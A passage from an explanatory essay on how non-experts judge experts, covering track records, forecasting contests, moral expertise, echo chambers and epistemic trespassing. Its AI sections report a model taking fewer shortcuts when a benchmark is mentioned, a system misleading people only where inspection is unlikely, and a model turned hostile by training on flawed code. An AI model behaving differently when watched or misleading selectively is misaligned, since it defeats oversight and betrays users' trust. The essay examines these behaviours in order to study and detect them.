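Huang tested this explanation by changing each assumption. Accuracy improved greatly when scientists waited until the 51st toss to consult anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their sources at random, because some listened to people with poor records. Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman got the opposite result in a similar model in 2022. The most reliable scientists ended up doing the research while the others listened to them. In this model, scientists learned slowly whom to consult and saw only the results of people they had consulted.

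Huang's model is mainly a reason to be wary of trusting experts because other experts admire them. It is less of a worry for a patient comparing two surgeons' results over ten years, because those records are long and neither surgeon gets good results just by adopting the other's opinions.

A novice who learns the right answer after each question can do nearly as well as the best expert without identifying who that is. The novice starts by giving every expert the same weight, then cuts an expert's weight by a fixed proportion after each mistake. For each question, the novice follows one expert chosen at random in proportion to their weights. With *N* experts and *T* yes-or-no questions, if the cut is the right size, the novice will on average make at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2) more mistakes than the best expert. For ten experts and 1,000 questions, that is about 34. But if the best expert is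 wrong 400 times, the novice may still be wrong about 434 times.

### What counts as a success?

Checking a track record assumes that people agree on which of the expert's answers were right. Levy points out that it can be hard to tell whether even a mechanic was right. If new brake pads work well, the driver knows that the mechanic fitted them properly, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Comparing mechanics by how often they replace brake pads would require allowing for how and where their customers drive.

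Levy thinks the problem is much worse in lasting public disputes, because the two sides disagree about what counts as success. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from COVID, but they probably also damaged the economy and people's mental health, and economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring these indirect effects. Researchers do not even agree on how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One study attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides to it and another more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, yet there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count, so a novice has little hope of judging predictions about subtler outcomes.

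Levy also argues that if track records could settle a dispute, people would usually have used them to settle it already. This explains well why some disputes last (climate sceptics, for example, reject the temperature record itself), but it doesn't apply to every choice a novice makes. A patient comparing two surgeons is asking a new question, and the surgeons' records may contain an answer that nobody has looked for.

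A layperson has to read track records carefully, because a surgeon with a higher overall death rate may be better with every kind of patient. Suppose one surgeon operates on 800 high-risk patients, of whom 6% die, and 200 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die. Another operates on 200 high-risk patients, of whom 8% die, and 800 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die. The first surgeon has the lower death rate in both groups, but 5% of her patients die overall, compared with 3.2% of the second surgeon's, because she treats more high-risk patients. Publishing such figures can also change what surgeons do. In 2003 David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals operated on healthier patients and sicker patients did worse.

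### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has its strongest track record in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Both AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, for example, come with versions in Lean. A small program at the core of Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check.

The check establishes that the formal statement is a theorem, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. Both VP and VNP include only formulas whose highest power does not grow too fast. Suppose someone included this condition in the definition of VP but forgot it in that of VNP. The formula *x*<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>, which takes only *n* multiplications to compute, would then belong to VNP but not to VP, and Lean would accept a short and uninteresting proof that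 the two differ. Finding this mistake takes someone who knows the subject, but they only have to read the definitions and the final statement.

Nobody finds a proof like this by luck, so it easily passes Goldman's test for expertise. But a track record made up of such proofs leaves out the failures. An AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep only those that the proof checker Lean accepts. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could publish proofs as flawless as those of a system that always succeeds. The proofs would not show how often either system is right without a checker.

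### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting provides a record that includes failures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Epoch AI notes that no model can have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. Studies that use past events are less trustworthy, and according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, many of them have acknowledged problems with information about the outcome leaking to the model.

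In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best AI model. By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was small enough to be due to chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but a novice can see why the objection matters without trusting the company.

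A more recent contest avoids this problem by using new human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The professionals' large lead has gone, though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

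Some of the AI systems' success may come from copying market prices rather than from their own forecasting ability. Half of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see a recent market price, which already combines many people's opinions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 sets of forecasts on these questions and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on a 100-point index without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it.

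The superforecasters and the best AI system, made by Cassi AI, came closest to beating the market. Both results come from a test that does not account for how many other tests Dominus ran. Dominus thinks this is fair because other people had singled out both in advance, which protects against luck in the same way as counting only the predictions someone makes after becoming famous.

### Scoring the forecasts about AI

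Some forecasts about AI are also now old enough to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including his own. The table gives some of the results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
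| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

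Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A novice who discounted the leaders' forecasts because of their financial interests, and relied on the superforecasters because of their excellent record in geopolitics, would have ended up with a less accurate forecast.

But several of these misses may reflect one mistake, because faster progress in AI raises both test scores and revenue. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have looked accurate on most rows of the table without knowing much about any of them.

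An expert's track record also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the loudest public predictions. By August, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. The misses included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These results are compatible with Todd's, because most forecasts can be too slow even if the most dramatic ones are too fast. Todd says that things company leaders expected within six months mostly happened in six to 18 months. A strict scorer would count many of those predictions as wrong.

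Measuring how far off a forecast was avoids this problem. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario of very rapid AI development. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%.

This record gives a reader slight reason to favour Aaronson's optimism about P versus NP over Fortnow's pessimism, since forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. But the problems AI has solved may be unlike the ones it hasn't. The two men's forecasts will also be difficult to score directly, because Aaronson gave no date by which he would be wrong, and although a proof could refute Fortnow at any time, nobody can confirm his forecast while he is alive.

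### From checked answers to unchecked ones

People mostly want an expert's help with questions they can't yet answer, so they have to assume that a good record will carry over to those questions. The superforecasters' results on AI show that it may not. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions may also fail to carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions.

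A patient deciding about an operation faces an even harder question, because she can find out how long she lives with it or without it, but not both. The institute is studying questions like this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Clinical trials make a similar comparison for groups of patients, though not for any one patient.

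A random sample helps when people can check an expert's answers but haven't. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the answers are wrong. This doesn't work if the sample contains only easy questions, or in fields where outsiders can never check an answer.

A track record can also mislead when the expert knows which answers people will check. A swindler, for example, may repay several small loans on time to get a large one. If an honest expert and a strategic one would both answer perfectly whenever someone is checking, a perfect record has a likelihood ratio of 1. A novice who starts out 90% confident that the expert is honest should still be 90% confident after checking a thousand correct answers. The novice learns that the expert can give correct answers, but not whether they will do so when nobody is checking.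 There is some evidence of this problem in AI systems. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer shortcuts when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

One remedy is to choose which answers to check only after the system has given them. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and deliberately misleads people in 1% of them. If inspectors check 500 at random and can recognize a misleading answer, they have less than a 1% chance of finding none. But a system that misleads people only once, on the answer where it matters most, has a 95% chance of going undetected. Inspectors could check every high-stakes answer, but people must act on some of those, such as advice on an urgent operation, before the check is finished.

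## What if nothing outside a field shows who is right?

Inspecting a random sample of an AI system's answers helps only if the inspectors can recognize a bad one. Many people can do this for a recipe or a train timetable. But recognizing a bad answer about whether it is wrong to eat meat may take the same good judgement as giving a good one. If so, a novice cannot use a track record.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test of expertise whose results outsiders can interpret, and no links to another field that has such a test. Axe-throwing is not a cognitive island, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Neither is aeronautical engineering. Hardly anyone can follow an engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the profession as a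 whole, and therefore its licences.

### Links to the mainland

Particle physics has no such test, but it is linked to fields that do. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists, and anyone can tell that reactors and bombs work. A layperson can therefore trust the engineers because of their results, and the physicists because the engineers trust them. Nguyen takes this idea from Kitcher's account of indirect calibration among scientists. In *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, Nguyen points out that distrust can spread in the same way. If every field that draws on some school of economics starts to fail its own tests, an outsider has a reason to doubt that school.

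When other people successfully use part of a field, that supports only the part they use. A working reactor is good evidence that physicists understand how uranium splits, but weak evidence for their theories of the early universe.

A field can also stop being an island when outsiders gain a way to test its experts. Nguyen lists number theory among the fields without such a test, because he cannot tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage". Proof checkers such as Lean now largely provide one. High finance before the 2008 crash had tests, but they were so hard to apply that the field worked much like an island for a while. Nguyen calls this a cognitive swamp.

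Nguyen thinks the most likely real islands are morality and aesthetics. A cruel person may not recognize good moral advice, and someone who dislikes free jazz may hear a brilliant solo as noise. He also thinks that no other field depends on the results of moral or aesthetic thinking. Even if medicine depends on moral judgements about consent, for instance, it doesn't test them, because a patient's recovery doesn't show whether the surgeon was right to operate without asking her.

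### Is expert advice useless on an island?

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that nobody can make use of moral experts, even if they exist. A moral expert very reliably gives correct moral advice, but the people who need that advice lack the moral discernment to see that it is correct. Asking for the expert's reasons doesn't help them, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes discernment too. Other experts can recognize the expert, but Cholbi thinks they don't need the advice.

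Nguyen rejects the assumption that experts don't need advice. Hardly anyone is a complete novice about morality, and even good judges are slow, biased or unsure about some things. He gives several examples:

- A teacher has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism. She asks a friend who nearly always reaches the same conclusions as she does, but much faster.
- A man knows that he misjudges which jokes about race are hurtful. He relies on a friend whose moral judgement has seemed sound on everything else.
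- A woman is hurt by a remark of her husband's but suspects that she is overreacting. She describes the conversation to a friend, who thinks the remark was malicious.

The man with the jokes takes a risk by assuming that people who judge well in one part of morality also judge well in another. All three also seem to judge their friends by how often those friends agree with them. If agreement were the only measure, nobody could recognize a better judge than themselves.

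Nguyen replies that you can also consider how you came to agree with someone. If an adviser's arguments keep changing your mind, and your old views look naive afterwards, the adviser probably judges better than you do. The same is true of a friend who keeps pointing out details in paintings that you had missed but can then see for yourself. This is close to Goldman's direct argumentative justification, since you must be able to appreciate the argument or detail once someone shows it to you.

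None of this helps complete novices, and Nguyen concedes that Cholbi may be right about them. If macroeconomics is an island, many voters are in that position.

### How poor judgement picks poor advisers

Someone who relies on their own judgement to choose advisers will choose badly if that judgement is bad enough. Those advisers then make the person's judgement worse, and the person uses it to choose the next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.

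Suppose two people face a series of yes-or-no moral questions, and one of them is right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Each has to choose between a good adviser, who is right 90% of the time, and a bad one, who is right 10% of the time. They choose whichever adviser agrees with them more often. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the better judge agrees with the good adviser on 66% of questions and with the bad one on 34%. For the worse judge, the figures are reversed. After a few dozen questions, the better judge will very probably have picked the good adviser, and the worse judge the bad one.

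If each person then adopts their adviser's view on a random half of the questions, the better judge will be right on 80% of them and the worse judge on only 20%. When they look for a second adviser, each will agree with candidates like their first adviser on 74% of questions, so they are even less likely to switch. Both people followed the same procedure. If they could learn the right answers to ten questions, the worse judge would probably see that their chosen adviser had got about nine wrong.

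Nguyen thinks people risk falling into a runaway echo chamber when they rely on experts to check their own views, use those same views to evaluate the experts, and have no independent way to detect failure. Such an echo chamber doesn't require laziness or malice, unlike the one Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described, in which the American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh and Fox News discredited rival sources to keep their audience.

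Nguyen seems to go too far in concluding that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on an island for anyone with flawed judgement. In the example, even someone who is right only 55% of the time would tend to choose the good adviser, given enough questions. But a person who is right about most of morality can still be wrong about nearly everything to do with one group of people, and might choose advisers on that subject very badly.

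A layperson could stop choosing and listen to everybody. Nguyen reports that Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models in 2014. It led people towards the truth only if the more confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread the most entrenched beliefs.

### When do people become skilled at all?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that confidence is a poor guide among real professionals too. They had expected to disagree about experts, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments. But they agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. Their surroundings must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen, and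 they must be able to learn those signs through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Researchers found that experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Careful interviews brought out the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein give a similar explanation for the failures of Tetlock's political forecasters, whose subject may be too complex to predict.

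In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds. Those who admired experts had often studied fields like physics, where the subject matter stays the same, while the sceptics had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour. His review found skill among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and judges of livestock, but poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

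Feedback can also be misleading. Robin Hogarth calls environments "kind" if they give people plentiful and accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his unwashed hands gave them typhoid, so his diagnoses always proved right. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a manager who hires only people with high test scores. The manager never finds out how the others would have performed, so experience can't show whether the test works.

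A field may therefore have little skill to find, or it may have plenty that outsiders can't see for themselves. Stock picking may be an example of the first, even though anyone can look up the results. Number theory before proof checkers was an example of the second. If nobody has the skill, the novice should not expect much from any expert, and may do better with a simple statistical rule. Kahneman and Klein note that such rules often beat professionals when the signs are weak, because the rules use those signs consistently. If the skill exists but is hidden, the novice should look for links to other fields.

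Novices can sometimes tell which problem they have by asking how an expert learns of mistakes. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but she can ask whether the surgeon hears about every patient who has complications later. Therapists often don't find out how former clients are doing, which may help explain Dawes's finding that experience added little to their results. This question works best for intuition, the only kind of expertise Kahneman and Klein discuss. People who reason slowly and explicitly, such as mathematicians, can find some of their mistakes by checking their reasoning, without waiting for results.

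### Are there moral experts?

Moral judgement might fail in either way. People who give moral advice get feedback, but mostly about whether the advice pleased someone. A friend who encourages you to leave your husband may hear how grateful you are without ever learning whether you did the right thing.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers, and sees no objection in principle to deferring to someone who is better at finding them. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she distinguishes such deference from relying on someone's knowledge of the facts. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is mostly trusting the historian about what each of them did. It is stranger for a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat to believe it is wrong only because his wife says so, when she knows no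 more about farming than he does. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that this looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal.

In a 2008 paper, *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise*, McGrath raised doubts about whether we can identify moral experts. She argued that there is no independent check, free of serious controversy, that shows who gets moral questions right. Philosophers also still disagree after years of studying ethics. She concluded that on hotly disputed moral questions, people have no more reason to suspect their opponents of error than to suspect themselves.

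Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that if everyone's moral judgement deserves equal weight, large majorities are probably right, and that this has uncomfortable consequences. Sherman sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but on this view would have to become highly confident that it is wrong, because most Americans think so.

Sherman also argues that someone who can't identify an expert may still be able to tell who is more likely to be mistaken. McGrath herself came to accept that opponents of slavery, for example, had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting its defenders' moral judgement. No independent check proves that money distorts moral judgement in particular, but money distorts judgement about so many other things that the inference is reasonable. Many defenders of slavery also relied on false claims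 about race, which can be checked from outside morality.

So Goldman's cue about interests still works on an island, at least in clear cases. McGrath doubts that any current dispute is so clear. Sherman tentatively argues that the disputes over same-sex marriage and the equality of women are clear enough, but opponents would presumably have their own account of whose judgement is distorted. Nguyen thinks that if morality is an island, an individual may find a good adviser, but people with very different moral views will never agree on how to license moral experts.

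Consistency provides another partial check. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone in front of it. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. In 2015 they tried again and encouraged participants to stop and consider other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were just as susceptible.

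The order of two stories can't change what is right, so we can tell that at least some of these judgements were mistaken without knowing the right answers. But the studies used a few artificial dilemmas, and philosophers may still be better at explaining what is at stake in a real one. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes a theory by David Weiss and James Shanteau that experts treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. Passing a test of this consistency would not prove much either, because an astrologer could treat every pair of similar horoscopes alike and still know nothing about the future. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against using a style of reasoning as the standard of expertise.

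### Asking an AI system what nobody can check

When developers train an AI system on mathematics and programming, it has almost ideal conditions for acquiring skill. The rules are regular, the system gets a vast amount of practice, and a computer checks each answer immediately. But people also ask these systems whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague. For such questions, developers rely largely on ratings by people or other AI systems. That feedback is also quick and plentiful, but it shows whether the raters liked the answer, not necessarily whether the answer was right.

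Hogarth and colleagues would ask how well the setting where the system learned matches the setting where people use it. In Kahneman and Klein's human example of a mismatch, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well, but this skill doesn't extend to judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analyst nor an onlooker can easily see where the skill ends.

Nobody can directly measure how reliable an AI system is on questions whose answers nobody can check, so there is only indirect evidence about whether reliability carries over to them from questions people can check. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning tended to keep or improve their other abilities, while those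 trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some. This is mildly encouraging about reinforcement learning, but researchers could check the answers to the other tasks too.

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported testing the consistency of language models' moral advice and finding that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. A model might advise against an action when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. People in the same experiments did not show this bias. It probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Newer models may not share it, and a user can easily check by asking the question both ways.

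Users may not notice such faults on their own. Also in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from the ethics columnist of *The New York Times*. If nothing outside morality shows who is right, these ratings depend on the raters' own moral judgement. They show that people liked the advice, but are weaker evidence that it was good.

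Training on a narrow task can also make a model's moral advice worse. In another 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, including some that praised the idea of AI enslaving people. So what a model learns from code can affect its answers to moral questions without making them more reliable.

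AI developers could create a runaway echo chamber by using one model to grade the next model's moral advice, and that model to grade the one after. Any flaw in the first grader's judgement could then grow with each generation. Asking people to review the grades would help only if those people judge well, and the developers would have to rely on their own moral views to choose them.

A user with reasonably good judgement can ask a chatbot which considerations they have overlooked, for example when deciding whether to report a colleague, and then judge for themselves how much each one matters. This uses the chatbot's wide knowledge without assuming that its verdict is right. But a person whose judgement is badly wrong may dismiss the considerations that matter most.

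## Where does an expert's authority end?

A novice who has found a real expert can still go wrong by trusting that expert on the wrong subject. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on how atoms bond. He later told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds and help people with cancer live longer. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title term for experts in one field passing judgement on questions in another, and gives Pauling as a leading example.

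### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne, a philosopher, treats a field as a set of questions. An expert in it needs enough evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser, someone who judges questions outside their own field, may lack the evidence, the skill or both. A surgeon who predicts house prices probably lacks both. A statistician who reanalyses one drug trial may have the skill but not know about earlier trials. A journalist who has read every paper on the drug may have the evidence but be unable to tell which trials were good. Ballantyne objects to their holding confident opinions on these questions, but not to their looking into them.

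Trespassing is hardest to notice on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. From the 1950s to the 1980s, for example, philosophers discussed whether people have free will mainly by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Then neuroscientists claimed to have found unconscious causes of apparently free choices, so a philosopher who says that people are free now seems to be judging neuroscience too. To avoid trespassing, a philosopher can learn the science, as Alfred Mele did, or answer only a narrower question, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism, though other fields may bear on that too.

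Ignoring relevant methods isn't always a mistake. A mechanic can skip a test for an engine fault that takes hours if he has reason to think that a reliable five-minute test is enough. But Ballantyne argues that people who know a question belongs to two fields have reason to doubt that the methods of one are enough, and should become less confident unless they have a good defence.

He considers three defences. Trespassers may say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is reasonable if the field is astrology, but outsiders often dismiss fields they don't understand. They may say that their own evidence settles the matter, but then they need to explain why the other experts are still arguing. Or they may say that their skills transfer to the new field.

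Skills sometimes transfer to new situations. In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted better when the target moved to a new depth. But in a 1985 study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People can also use a skill where it doesn't apply. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

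Ballantyne concludes that trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their own field, should not assume their skills have transferred without a track record in the new field. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz, we should ask to hear some. Novices can likewise ask an expert who has changed subjects for evidence of success in the new one. Even if the skills have transferred, the trespasser still needs the new field's evidence.

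### Why success breeds confidence elsewhere

In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says that the craftsmen of Athens thought their skill made them wise about other important matters. Ballantyne partly attributes such confidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize how little they know. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) regards this effect as largely a statistical artefact. If people's estimates of their own test scores are only loosely related to their real scores, the lowest scorers will on average overrate themselves and the highest scorers will underrate themselves, even if low scorers are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

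Mars proposes that real expertise causes the error. Experts learn to trust the feeling of recognizing a pattern, and a problem in another field can produce the same feeling if it looks similar on the surface. Novices don't have this feeling, so they proceed more carefully. Mars therefore predicts that experts will do worse than novices on problems that look familiar but work differently, though the support for this comes from earlier research on learning, not a new experiment. The proposal does suggest why a chemist might feel confident about vitamin C, a simple molecule, and overlook how hard it is to find out what a molecule does for a patient.

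### Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling knew something about medicine. In 1949 he and his colleagues traced sickle-cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* (1970), he relied heavily on a Swiss trial at a ski camp that Guido Ritzel published in 1961. Among 279 skiers, those who took a gram of vitamin C a day caught 17 colds, and those who took a placebo caught 31. Pauling concluded that people in general could prevent colds this way.

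In 2013 Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker published a Cochrane review of the vitamin C trials. Among more than 10,000 participants from the general population, taking vitamin C every day made almost no difference to how many colds people caught. It shortened adults' colds by about 8%, or roughly half a day in a week-long cold. But in five small trials of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under heavy physical strain, it halved the number of colds. Ritzel's result may have been real. If so, Pauling's mistake was to assume that what worked for skiers would work for everyone.

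The claim about cancer did worse. In 1976 Pauling and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported on 100 terminally ill patients given vitamin C, usually about 10 grams a day. On average they had lived more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital's records. But nobody had assigned the patients at random, so those who received the vitamin may have been less ill to begin with.

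Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran two randomized trials. The first, published in 1979, found no benefit. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their immune systems. For the second, published in 1985, they gave either vitamin C or a placebo to 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had not had chemotherapy, and again found no benefit. Pauling objected that the patients had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. Ballantyne recounts that Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, and that vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

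Cameron had given many patients their first doses through a vein, while the Mayo Clinic used only pills. This difference did turn out to matter, since researchers later showed that pills produce far lower concentrations in the blood. Trials of intravenous vitamin C have given mixed results. In 2022 a Chinese trial with 442 bowel cancer patients found that adding it to chemotherapy did not delay the disease's progression. In 2024 an American trial with 34 pancreatic cancer patients reported a median survival of 16 months with it and 8 months without, but such a small trial needs repeating. These results don't justify the confidence Pauling had in the 1970s.

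A novice in 1980 who judged experts by their credentials would have found few more impressive than Pauling, who had also won the Nobel Peace Prize. But most cancer specialists disagreed with him, and a novice could learn the result of the first randomized trial without knowing any chemistry. Pauling's prizes were evidence of his ability as a chemist but gave little reason to think he could judge a clinical trial better than people who ran them.

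### Is crossing a boundary always wrong?

Philosophers disagree about how much to count as trespassing. Levy says that Mikkel Gerken and Watson define it as simply crossing a boundary between fields, and so find much of it harmless. Scientists who work together routinely cross these boundaries. Gerken argues in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) that scientists who tell collaborators something outside their own expertise can seriously hamper the work but can also help it. Watson sees nothing wrong with experts questioning the conclusions of a closely related field.

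Levy prefers a narrower definition, under which experts trespass only if they settle a question outside their field by assessing the evidence for themselves. Suppose an anaesthetist asks whether a surgeon has noticed that a patient's kidneys are failing. The anaesthetist has crossed a boundary but isn't trespassing, because they have raised a question without answering it. An anaesthetist who accepts a kidney specialist's answer isn't trespassing either, because the judgement is the specialist's. Pauling trespassed under both definitions. As Levy accepts, much of this dispute is about words, but the narrower definition is more useful to a novice because it picks out the cases that give reason to worry.

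Even these cases sometimes turn out well. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. Luis Alvarez, for example, had won a Nobel Prize for particle physics before he began studying what killed the dinosaurs. In 1980 he, his geologist son Walter and two nuclear chemists reported that a thin clay layer from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare on the earth's surface but more common in asteroids, so they concluded that an asteroid had struck the earth. Many palaeontologists objected, but in 1991 researchers identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico, and most scientists now accept that the impact was at least a major cause of the extinction.

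Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass alone. Working with an expert from the other field can give a trespasser what he calls an "easement", a right of way across someone else's land. But Pauling and Alvarez both had such a collaborator, Pauling in Cameron and Alvarez in his son, and Ballantyne concedes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a collaborator's views are typical of the field. Later evidence separated the two cases. Other researchers found the iridium at more sites and then found the crater, while vitamin C pills failed in randomized trials. A novice who had to choose before that evidence came in would have had good reason to side with the specialists both times, and would have been wrong about the dinosaurs.

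Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But trespassers almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and when to be cautious about dissenting, which comes from long experience in a field. This seems to fit Pauling better than ignorance does, since he could read a trial report but treated each unwelcome result as someone else's mistake.

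### Borrowed authority

Ballantyne's argument for becoming less confident applies to people who realize that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently did not. In *What’s wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021), Joshua DiPaolo holds that an explanation of why trespassing is wrong should also cover people like Pauling, and should depend on their being experts. A barber who recommended vitamin C to his customers would have had no better evidence than Pauling, but would have misled far fewer people. In Levy's summary of the argument, expertise has a social role, and trespassing experts can use their status to give their opinions weight they haven't earned. On this view, part of the wrong is done to the audience, even if the expert is sincere.

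Gerken's remedy is for experts to say when they are not speaking as experts, if listeners might otherwise think they are. His example is a specialist in atmospheric composition whom a television reporter asks about marine life. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, thinks this may be enough on television but not in court. Jurors may forget a brief disclaimer after hours of testimony. They also know that judges are supposed to admit only qualified experts, so letting a witness continue suggests that the witness is qualified. Satta would therefore bar expert witnesses from giving expert opinions outside their field.

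Satta's main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat on a guard during an escape attempt in 1988. The state charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. But a psychologist testified for the prosecution that most experts accepted about ten cases of transmission through saliva, and an orthopaedic surgeon testified that there were documented cases. A virologist who directed research on HIV testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown such transmission. The jury convicted Weeks, and three courts upheld the verdict.

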